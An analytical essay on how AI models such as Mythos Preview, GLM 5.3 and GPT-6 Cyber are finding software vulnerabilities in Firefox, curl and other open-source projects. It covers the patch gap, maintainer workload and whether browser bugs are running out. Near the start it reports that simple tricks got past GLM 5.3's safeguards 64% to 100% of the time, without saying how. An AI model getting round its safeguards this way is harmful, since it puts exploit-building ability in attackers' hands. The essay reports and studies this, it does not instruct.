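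Z.ai released GLM 5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, concluded that GLM 5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch's experience is consistent with Anthropic's findings.

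Other estimates of the head start are slightly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber tests to estimate that GLM 5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

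A half-year head start is useful for a browser that updates itself, because most regular Firefox users should have installed the April fixes long before August. It helps much less with a bug that Mozilla finds today, because an attacker needs less ability to work out a bug from its fix than to find it unaided. Holley describes this situation, in which stronger models found the bugs and a weaker one may be able to exploit them once it has the fixes. So even if defenders stay ahead in finding bugs, their fixes can help attackers who have older models.

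The best closed models have also improved. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of the machine, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). If open models stay about six months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by the middle of 2027.

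### More fixes, more clues

Finding bugs faster makes the delay before users are patched more important. SecurityLab reports that since February Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Each fix permanently removes a flaw once users install it, but until then attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

The average number of fixes that are public but not yet released is roughly the number published per day multiplied by the number of days each one waits. The first row below uses 25 fixes a month, about Mozilla's rate in 2025, and the 19-day wait from the June study. The other rows assume seven times as many fixes.

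| Fixes per month | Days from public fix to release | Fixes public but not released |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 16 |
| 175 | 19 | 111 |
| 175 | 7 | 41 |
| 175 | 2.7 | 16 |

To keep the number of exposed flaws at its old level, Mozilla would have to cut the wait from 19 days to less than three. The 19-day figure is a median for 18 fixes to one component, so the real average could be quite different. Mozilla has moved to weekly updates, which helps a lot, but Holley notes that a browser needs several days of testing before each release and users don't always install an update straight away.

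These flaws were in Firefox before anyone fixed them, so the table doesn't show how much more dangerous the browser has become. Fixing them changes who can use them. A spy agency that had secretly been using a flaw loses it when users update, but for a couple of weeks the fix gives a clue to criminals who could never have found the flaw themselves. Most of the flaws would be little use on their own. For people who restart their browser promptly, the permanent removal of hundreds of bugs is probably worth a short period of extra risk.

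Publishing fixes is bad for the devices that Schneier and Raghavan worried about, which may never get the updates. If such a device contains an open-source component and isn't updated, every fix published for that component gives attackers information without protecting the device's owner. This is the strongest part of the case that attackers gain from the delay, and Mozilla's success with Firefox does little to weaken it.

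### Attacks on real users

Since April, people have published working exploit code for at least three Firefox flaws, but the records for those flaws show no attacks on users.

Nebula Security released code that exploits one of these flaws after Mozilla had fixed it in Firefox 151.0.3. The Hacker News (2026) reported that visiting a malicious page was enough to trigger the flaw, and that it also worked against Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox. The flaw gave an attacker control only inside the browser's sandbox, so Nebula combined it with a separate Linux kernel flaw to take over an Android device. As of 28 July, The Hacker News had found nothing to establish that anyone had used the Firefox flaw against real users. The flaw had been in Firefox since version 147, so it was still there after the fixes in Firefox 150.

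The other two vulnerabilities appeared in an advisory on 14 July. Mozilla (2026) rated both critical and stated that exploit code was public, but that it was "not aware of any attacks in the wild". Arghire reported this correctly for SecurityWeek in *Critical Vulnerabilities Patched With Fresh Chrome 150, Firefox 152 Updates*. Ojha (2026) wrongly reported attacks in the headline of an article for the security company Qualys, *Mozilla Firefox Zero-day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks*, and a reader pointed out the mistake in a comment.

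More than four months later, one of the two flaws was still not known to have been used in an attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-15718* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, notes that on 26 November the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and that no other source reported exploitation. The entry puts the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at 0.3%.

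This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for Firefox, but it isn't conclusive. A careful attacker who uses a browser exploit on a few chosen people may go unnoticed for a long time. GLM 5.3 had also been available for only about three months by then, and Epoch had published its results less than a month earlier.

Attacks in general did increase. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it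 had seen.

The rise began soon after GLM 5.3 came out, but that timing doesn't show that the model caused it. Attacking known flaws before people install the fix is an old method, which doesn't count against the patch-gap argument. Installing updates promptly is good practice, though it helps only once an update is available.

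## Who does the work of fixing what AI finds

AI models now find bugs much faster than people fix them. Anthropic wrote in May, six weeks into Project Glasswing, that progress on security used to be limited by how quickly vulnerabilities could be found, but is now limited by how quickly they can be verified, reported and patched. Mozilla's hope of winning therefore depends on its engineers as well as the model, and most open-source projects have far fewer engineers.

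### Two engineers for each Firefox fix

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than the 258 it fixed in all of 2025. The April figure and the monthly figures summed for the 2025 total come from Mozilla's chart, as copied out by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

People wrote those fixes. Mozilla asked a model to draft a patch for each bug, but engineers usually couldn't ship the draft and used it as a guide, according to BitcoinWorld's *How Anthropic’s Mythos AI transformed Firefox security in just months* (2026), a version of a TechCrunch report. Grinstead said one engineer wrote each patch and another reviewed it. "We have not found it to be automatable," he added. A patch that stops one test page from crashing the browser may leave the underlying mistake in place or break websites that relied on the old behaviour, so someone who knows the code has to check it.

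The work was hard, but more than 100 people contributed code, which made it possible. Mozilla fixed 560 security bugs from February to April. If 100 people had shared them evenly, each would have written five or six fixes and reviewed as many. Axios reported in March that Mozilla had to pull in several engineering teams to deal with the first hundred or so reports from Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's current division of the work is less clear. In November Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla uses frontier models to "identify and fix" security bugs, but that phrase could equally describe the practice in May, when models drafted patches and engineers wrote the real ones. Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, gave a talk at Pass the SALT in the summer, *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), on the theme that models can speed up some security work but engineers must review and integrate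 the results carefully.

Other evidence from late 2026 suggests the bottleneck Grinstead described remains. In August, Anthropic let more organisations scan their code with its newer model, Mythos 5, and TNW (2026) reported that a person had to review and approve every patch. In November, the developers of the data-transfer program curl were still doing most of the work on fixes themselves, even when an AI report came with a patch.

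### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Someone posted the figures for 22 May to a mailing list at Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security work, so readers can see how they have changed.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
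| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

(The first figure for suspected vulnerabilities covers only Mythos Preview, and the second covers other Claude models too.)

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 more reports and learned of 532 more fixes, or about 6.6 reports for every fix. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

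In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most of the reports were recent, it might have missed fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now. Even if all 629 fixes were for the first 1,596 reports, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

Reports also queue before they reach maintainers. Anthropic engaged six security firms to check its models' findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of them valid. Only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers, although some of the rest may duplicate bugs others had already reported. Anthropic attributes much of the delay to its own and its partners' limited capacity.

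Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, read these figures less charitably. He welcomed the findings but thought it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the details against what it recorded at the time. However, the fingerprints don't help anyone judge today how serious the unfixed bugs are.

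About five months after the launch, VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. This understates maintainers' speed, because Anthropic had not yet sent them most of the findings. They had fixed about 9% of those they had received. VulnCheck also counted 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, more than maintainers had fixed. If VulnCheck's 202 fixes and Anthropic's 629 in November measure the same thing, fixes tripled in about two months, so repair may have started to speed up.

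Companies seem to fix vulnerabilities in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't give their severity, so they may have been easier to fix than the open-source bugs. Anthropic said companies were faster because they can change their own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

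### Krikorian's argument about unpaid maintainers

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, had warned about those volunteers in the New York Times on 15 April, six days before the Firefox announcement. *It's the End of the Internet as We Know It* (Krikorian, 2026) argues that the internet used to be safe enough because few people could write software and few could find the worst bugs in it, and that AI is removing both kinds of scarcity.

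Nobody pays the maintainers of much of the software that then needs repair. Krikorian's examples are FFmpeg, which is maintained by volunteers and handles much of the video people watch online, and OpenBSD, which is funded by donations and protects sensitive networks. Mythos Preview had found old flaws in both. He contrasts their developers with the companies that built fortunes on free software and never had to pay for its upkeep. He expects organisations with money to get powerful new tools first and protect themselves, while a programmer who has patched critical code in his spare time for 20 years has neither a security team nor access to the model.

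He made the same case in a June interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*. He recalled Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which he said had only two maintainers. He opposes restricting models for the sake of security and would rather get them to the right people faster. He also wants every company that ships open-source code to contribute money, and AI companies to contribute engineering time and security staff.

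Krikorian is right about who got access first, and his own employer was among them. Stenberg's weeks of waiting for access to Mythos Preview also support his point. But a maintainer who gets the model will find more bugs, which helps only if somebody has time to fix them.

### What Anthropic has offered

Anthropic replies that it has given open-source projects early access, credits, money and tools. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in model usage credits across the whole programme and $4 million in donations. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security groups, received $2.5 million of the donations, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Krikorian acknowledged that this was more than any other AI company had given.

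In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* added a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. Its grants are for work that includes patching flaws in widely used projects. Anthropic has also shared the instructions and harness that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview, though in May it offered them to the security teams of "qualifying customers", and few volunteers qualify. Cisco, another Glasswing partner, published a design for a similar system that anyone can use.

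The outside firms that check findings may help maintainers most, because they throw out false reports that maintainers would otherwise have to read. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without that check by November. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

The credits Anthropic is giving away are for its own product, and they pay for computing. The $4 million in cash is small compared with the work required. Split across all the vulnerabilities Anthropic has reported, it would come to less than $800 each, which might pay a good engineer for a day.

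### Why better reports can mean more work

Until recently, maintainers complained mostly about incorrect reports. Mozilla described the problem as an "asymmetric cost", because anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem" in code, while the maintainer has to spend valuable time working out that there isn't one.

When a bug report includes a reproducible test case, the maintainer can run it and see whether the program crashes. SC Media (2026) quoted Mozilla as saying that the minimal test cases in Anthropic's first reports let its security team "quickly verify and reproduce each issue". This is why Mozilla could accept large batches of crashes that nobody at Anthropic had checked.

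A test case reduces the work of checking a report, but not the work of fixing the bug. In an invented example, a project receives 100 reports, and each real bug takes ten hours to fix.

| | Plausible text, no test | Report with a working test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check each report | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Share that are real | 5% | 90% |
| Total time checking | 300 hours | 25 hours |
| Total time fixing | 50 hours | 900 hours |
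| Total | 350 hours | 925 hours |

The good reports are a far better use of time, taking about ten hours per fixed bug instead of 70. But they also create more than twice as much work in total, and a conscientious maintainer can't ignore it. A project that was barely keeping up with bad reports may therefore fall behind when it gets good ones.

### curl, from slop to overload

This is roughly what happened to curl. Stenberg was already "fed up" with AI-generated reports in 2025 and still complaining about them at the start of 2026, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. He closed curl's bug bounty programme on HackerOne but later returned to the platform. Heise attributes the return to HackerOne managing reports better than GitHub does, so curl may have gone back without paying rewards again.

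The security reports sent to curl got better sometime in March. By late May, when Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, about the pressure, the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. For each report, he or a colleague has to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, write an advisory and keep the reporter informed. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever. His wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his hours, and he was also worried about his teammates.

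"There's a tsunami coming over us and all we can do is swim," Stenberg wrote. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but he didn't expect many to do it.

The workload had not eased by autumn. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says that false and invented reports had almost stopped since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months had involved AI, and most were accurate, which he calls a "much harder" problem. He had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, compared with 188 in curl's whole history as of May. Some readers tell him to ignore anything that comes from AI, but he replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws.

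One report from September supports him, because a project that ignored AI reports would have missed the flaw it described. Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used its new OSS Scanner to find a use-after-free bug in curl's upload code. A malicious server could in principle exploit the bug to run its own code on the victim's machine. The attack needed an upload of about the right size and an unusually convenient memory layout, so the most likely result was a crash. Curl still rated the flaw high, and Stenberg had written in May that the last curl flaw with that rating dated from October 2023. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

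At the end of October curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects that sign up. The first email arrived on 5 November and claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Curl's maintainers went through the 45 in the following days:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
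| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The wrong one was backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms found valid. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, below curl's average for the year. Curl had recently raised its threshold, partly because models keep finding odd combinations of options that no real program would use. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

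Some of the 4,458 reports without a fix in Anthropic's backlog may not need an urgent one, because a bug can count as valid there even if the maintainer sees no reason to treat it as a security problem. The curl case probably overstates how common such bugs are in the backlog, since other AI tools had already searched curl for more than a year and Anthropic says it gives priority to serious flaws.

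Even trivial bugs took time. Most of the suggested patches needed human work, partly because the reports were far too long, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. If he and the eight other core maintainers he thanks in another post had shared the 41 bugs evenly, each would have received four or five from a single email, about as many as each of Mozilla's 100 contributors would have fixed in three months. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if later reports were equally trivial.

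The curl project has tried to spread the work by making reports of minor vulnerabilities public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. It has had a better experience with AISLE, whose staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl and written several dozen changes to its code. That is close to what Krikorian asked for, though AISLE also benefits from the publicity.

### Apache and Ronacher

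The Apache Software Foundation has been more welcoming. Over three days in August, its security and tooling teams scanned 230 of its code repositories with Mythos 5. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the teams prepared with the projects beforehand and passed on the findings through the usual private channel. The projects had started on fixes when the foundation published this account, which it called a report on work in progress, so it is too early to know whether they can keep up with the findings.

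Apache differs from curl in ways that probably matter more than its attitude. It asked for the scans and chose when to run them. It has central teams that can sort the results before a volunteer sees them, and it received $1.5 million of Anthropic's donations. Curl belongs to no foundation or company. Stenberg values that freedom but admits it leaves the project "a little under-powered at times".

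In *Gaslighting Openness*, Armin Ronacher (2026), a longtime open-source developer, worries about several broader strains on open source, including low-quality AI output, code that takes less and less effort to write, and big companies that are starting to shut others out. He also objects that people increasingly describe open access as irresponsible, so his view on who should have powerful tools is close to Krikorian's. His June complaint about AI slop seems to contradict Stenberg, who says it had nearly vanished by then. They may both be right, since Stenberg is talking only about security reports to one project and Ronacher is talking about open source in general.

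### Software with nobody to fix it

All of these projects at least have someone to read a report. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving 1,452 (29%) unanswered. Some of those were only days old, and some maintainers fix bugs without replying. But some reports must have gone to abandoned projects, where more credits or better test cases make no difference.

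When a project has no maintainer, somebody else has to write the fix, publish a new version and persuade every user to update. Many users won't know they have the software, because it came inside another product. If nobody takes on this work, finding the bug mainly helps attackers, who don't need a maintainer's cooperation. Stenberg thinks too many open-source projects still depend entirely on a single maintainer, so the number of projects without one is likely to grow if overworked maintainers quit.

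Krikorian also points to a newer kind of unmaintained software. A shop owner can now describe the stock-control system she wants and have AI write it, often without any security review. She has no maintainer to turn to and probably couldn't judge a vulnerability report. He proposes building security into the tools that write such programs, since she can't repair them afterwards.

### The load on organisations that install the fixes

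Fixes also make work for the people who install them. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own releases to "continue trending larger for some time". In late October, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159 and 52 in a Chrome update, four of them for critical flaws.

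For some organisations, more fixes mean little extra work. Installing one Firefox update takes the same effort whether it contains 20 fixes or 167, so a company that installs every browser update automatically will hardly notice the difference. The extra work is much greater for a company that reviews each vulnerability before deciding what to patch, and Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug it finds itself. It is also greater where each update needs testing or downtime, because fixing bugs faster usually means more updates and bigger ones.

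Minor flaws add to this load. When the curl project confirms a vulnerability, everyone who ships curl in a product may have to check whether it affects them, and curl has an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg complains that a flaw nobody would trigger still creates work for "a whole world that has to act on them". He can't decline to register it, because someone can appeal and another body will then issue the CVE. His stricter threshold for what counts as a vulnerability therefore saves time for many people outside the project.

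Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. That closes the patch gap sooner but raises the risk that a faulty update will break something, which a hospital may reasonably fear more than an attack. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and logs detailed enough to reveal a break-in.

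## Whether Firefox is running out of bugs to find

Fixing bugs and installing patches would take less work if most of the bugs were gone. Holley expects defenders to get there because he thinks Firefox's defects are finite and AI can now find them. Security researchers had much the same argument about whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense" long before AI models could find bugs.

### Sparse or dense

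The argument was originally about whether US spy agencies should keep the flaws they discover for their own attacks or tell software makers about them. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) thought the answer depended on how many flaws there are. Defenders can fix most flaws if they are sparse, and each fix may well remove one that another country has already found. But if flaws are plentiful, two countries will mostly find different ones, so fixing those that one country knows about hardly affects the other.

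*I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014) argues that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but fixing one out of six thousand has "no detectable value". By the same reasoning, the value of the 271 fixes Mozilla announced in April depends on how many vulnerabilities Firefox had at the time. The fixes removed 90% of them if there were 300, but less than 1% if there were 30,000, in which case most attackers would not have noticed.

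Geer believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and publish them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Two researchers found Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw, within two days of each other after everyone had missed it for two years. Fixing the flaws that are easiest to find therefore helps even if the total is huge, and Schneier expected a lot from tools that find whole classes of flaws automatically. His agreement with Mozilla in 2026 is consistent with that view.

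Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a position between the two. It argues that vulnerabilities are sparse in a few programs that experts have searched hard, such as Chrome and OpenSSL, so fixing them there makes a difference. Firefox would be one of these programs. It adds that there is so much other software, changing so fast, that all the fixes together barely affect the total. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes instead that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. That could be true even of a program with a finite number of flaws, if programmers keep adding new ones.

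### Rescorla's attempt to measure it

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to settle the question with data. He reasoned that if people are using up the flaws in a particular version of a program, they should find fewer as time goes on. In the simplest model, the rate of discovery after time *t* is

N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at the start and b measures how quickly people find them. If the rate stays flat instead, the supply is effectively endless.

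He took a public database of vulnerabilities from May 2003 and studied the programs with the most entries. In Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, he found no significant decline in discoveries. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a program, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. His most optimistic estimate came from pooling all 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. That estimate implied that people find half of a program's flaws in roughly two and a half years, though he gives three and a half years elsewhere in the paper and his fitted curve works out at 2.8. He could not rule out the possibility that fixing flaws did nothing to reduce the supply.

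Rescorla concluded that fixing a flaw nobody else would have found can cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened, because of what is now called the patch gap. He saw automatic updates as one way to reduce the problem. Firefox has them, so the trade-off is better for Firefox than for most of the programs he studied.

The main weakness of Rescorla's method is that he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. His only indicator was the number of flaws they found, which was also what he was trying to explain. By his reasoning, Mozilla's steady monthly fixes in 2025 might have suggested that Firefox had an endless supply of bugs. The jump in fixes in April, once Mozilla had better tools, showed that the steady rate had reflected the limits of the searchers more than the number of bugs left.

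Later research on OpenBSD did find a decline. Ozment predicted one in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and his larger 2006 study with Stuart Schechter found that it started later and was slower than he had expected. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, so this example is encouraging but probably not typical.

### How often two people find the same bug

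Researchers can also judge how many flaws a program has by checking how often people find the same ones. If two people search it independently and keep reporting the same flaws, there probably aren't many.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits in 2017. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public. Over the whole life of the collection, though, 40% of the flaws became public. One of RAND's researchers pointed out in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that the result can vary greatly with the length of time examined.

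Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 14% for Firefox. These figures are higher than RAND's yearly rate partly because people who report bugs for a reward often search the same obvious places, while a group that builds exploits for secret use has good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss.

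By Rescorla's reasoning, the overlap puts a rough upper limit on the total number of flaws. If every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, the chance of rediscovery can't exceed the share of all flaws that people ever find. A 14% overlap would then mean that people find at least 14% of Firefox's serious flaws, so the total would be at most about seven times the number found. In practice, easy flaws produce most of the overlap, so the total could be much larger.

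*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the rediscovery of flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, to estimate how hard flaws are to find. It concluded that finding and patching them makes it harder for attackers to find others. So even before AI models could find such flaws, there was some evidence that browsers did not have too many for patching to help.

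### Firefox fixes since May

The number of Firefox bugs Mozilla fixes each month seems to have fallen over the summer and then risen again. If Mozilla were close to finding every bug, the number should have fallen since April and stayed low.

According to SecurityLab's October figure, Mozilla had made more than seven times as many fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. If its 258 fixes in 2025 were spread evenly over the year, subtracting the 560 from February to April 2026 leaves roughly 130 to 160 a month from May to October. That is about a third of April's total, but at least six times the 2025 rate.

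The table gives more detail by release. It leaves out several releases, so its rows don't add up to a total for the period.

| Release | Date | Security bugs fixed | Severity and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | about 354 | 271 found with Mythos Preview |
| Firefox 152 update | 14 July | at least 2 | 2 critical, with exploit code already public |
| Firefox 157 | 29 September | 76 | 38 high, 29 moderate, 9 low |
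| Firefox 158 | 13 October | at least 21 | First 20 all high: 9 from Mozilla, 6 from OpenAI, 5 from others |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | Includes the zero-day that Epoch reported |
| Firefox 160.0.1 | 17 November | 2 | Both high, both from Mozilla |

The figures for Firefox 157 come from Antipov's (2026) SecurityLab article, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*. According to its headline, Mozilla called almost half of the 76 flaws critical, but according to the article's text, none were critical and exactly half were rated high. The total is consistent with Arghire (2026), *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*, which covers both browsers' updates that week. The entries for Firefox 158 come from Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), and those for the November update from Mozilla's *Security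 Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026).

Antipov warns against comparing the 76 bugs fixed in Firefox 157 with the number of entries in older advisories, which used rollups that group several bugs into one entry. Firefox 150's advisory had 41 entries but covered about 354 bugs, so Firefox 157 fixed about a fifth as many.

Mozilla also issued main releases more often, every two weeks from Firefox 157 to Firefox 161 on 24 November, compared with every four weeks in the spring. At that pace, the 167 fixes in Firefox 159 would amount to about 360 a month, not far below April's total, though one large release doesn't establish a trend.

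Together, Firefox 157, 158 and 159 fixed at least 264 bugs. If SecurityLab's October figure includes them, Mozilla fixed only about 100 to 140 a month from May to late September. SecurityWeek's headlines on Chrome and Firefox suggest a similar rise in the autumn. On 2 September Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities*, reported only "dozens" of fixes for the two browsers together. The headline figure was over 100 at the end of the month and over 200 in late October. (Mozilla may still have been grouping its own bugs in early September, which would make that release look smaller.)

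Fixes also lag behind discoveries. Mozilla's bug tracker numbers reports in the order they arrive. One of the two flaws fixed on 17 November has a number only 171 higher than a flaw fixed five weeks earlier in Firefox 158, so the two must have been reported at about the same time. A large release may therefore fix bugs found over several months, as Firefox 150 did.

### The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found

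Part of the autumn rise came from outside Mozilla. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model adapted for security work, to a small group of approved customers. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high-severity, and had shown that 30 known issues were more severe than reported. OpenAI's researchers gave Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and suggested fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

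Mozilla's advisories confirm that OpenAI had been reporting serious flaws for weeks. Firefox 157 fixed two that Amy Burnett of OpenAI had found, both in the part of the browser that compiles JavaScript and WebAssembly. The Firefox 158 advisory credits her with at least six more. These may be among the 81, but the advisories don't name a model.

The 81 are strong evidence against the view that Firefox was nearly free of bugs by autumn. Mythos Preview's 271 finds had included 180 rated high, and another company found almost half that number again after Mozilla had spent months searching with several models. The result for the 30 known issues is also troubling, because somebody had underestimated them even though Mozilla normally assumes the worst when it rates a bug. A low rating can delay a fix.

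However, the finding contradicts only part of Holley's forecast. He also predicted that future models would not uncover kinds of flaw that people had never imagined. Burnett's finds in Firefox 158 were all familiar kinds of bug: memory errors, mistakes in compiling code, and a number that grew too large for its space. The models are finding more of these bugs, which fits Holley's view that an expert could have found each one.

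It is harder to tell why GPT-6 Cyber found these bugs. It may be better at finding bugs than earlier models. On ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also produced 948 Linux exploits, while an earlier OpenAI model produced 166 with the same harness. But both tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they are only indirect evidence that it is better at finding them. OpenAI may instead have searched files that Mozilla's pipeline had ranked as less promising, or code that Mozilla had added since the spring.

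### What a monthly count can show

The number of fixes in a month depends on how many bugs are in the code, how hard people search, how good their tools are, and how many new bugs programmers add. The count may fall because few bugs remain, or only because Mozilla's engineers went back to other work after the emergency in April. It may also rise because the browser is getting worse or because somebody has started using a stronger model.

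A steady count is even less informative. Suppose programmers add 100 bugs to a browser every month, and defenders search it once a month and fix the same share of the bugs present each time. Whatever that share is, the number of fixes eventually settles at 100 a month, because defenders can't keep fixing more bugs than programmers add. But the number of bugs left can vary enormously depending on the share.

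| Share of bugs found in each search | Bugs fixed each month | Bugs left after each search | Average searches needed to find a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 11 | 1.1 |

In the last row, Holley's forecast has nearly come true, because almost every bug disappears within a month or so. In the first, attackers have 900 bugs to look for. Someone who saw only the monthly fixes could not tell the two apart. (The example treats all bugs as equally easy to find, which they aren't.)

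The same model explains how a jump like April's could occur without a sudden increase in new bugs. If defenders go from finding 10% of the bugs in each search to finding 50%, they fix 500 in the first month, then 300, then 200, and after several more months they are back to fixing about 100. The decline in Firefox fixes over the summer looks a little like this. But the autumn rise means something else changed. A stronger AI model or a second group of searchers would be enough to start another jump.

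### Old bugs and new ones

The last column of the table suggests that the age of bugs when defenders find them is a better measure than the monthly count. If Mozilla had removed most of the old bugs, nearly all its new fixes would be for recently introduced ones.

Mozilla still maintains Firefox 115, the version from 2023 that contained at least 55 of the bugs fixed in April. Mozilla's list of advisories includes security fixes to this version published on 13, 20 and 27 October and on 10 and 24 November. The version gets few changes apart from fixes, so most of the flaws in those advisories had probably been in Firefox for at least three years. Mozilla was therefore still fixing old bugs seven months after its announcement, though the list doesn't show whether it was fixing dozens at a time or only one or two.

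The components that Mozilla repaired in Firefox 157 suggest a mixture of old and new bugs. They include WebGPU, a fairly recent feature that gives web pages access to the graphics chip, so many of its bugs must be recent too. Mozilla also repaired XSLT, the old document-conversion code in which Mythos Preview had found a 20-year-old use-after-free. Antipov lists another use-after-free there, which might be a mistake in a recent repair. But it might equally be decades old, in which case searching a component and finding one serious bug was not enough to rule out similar ones.

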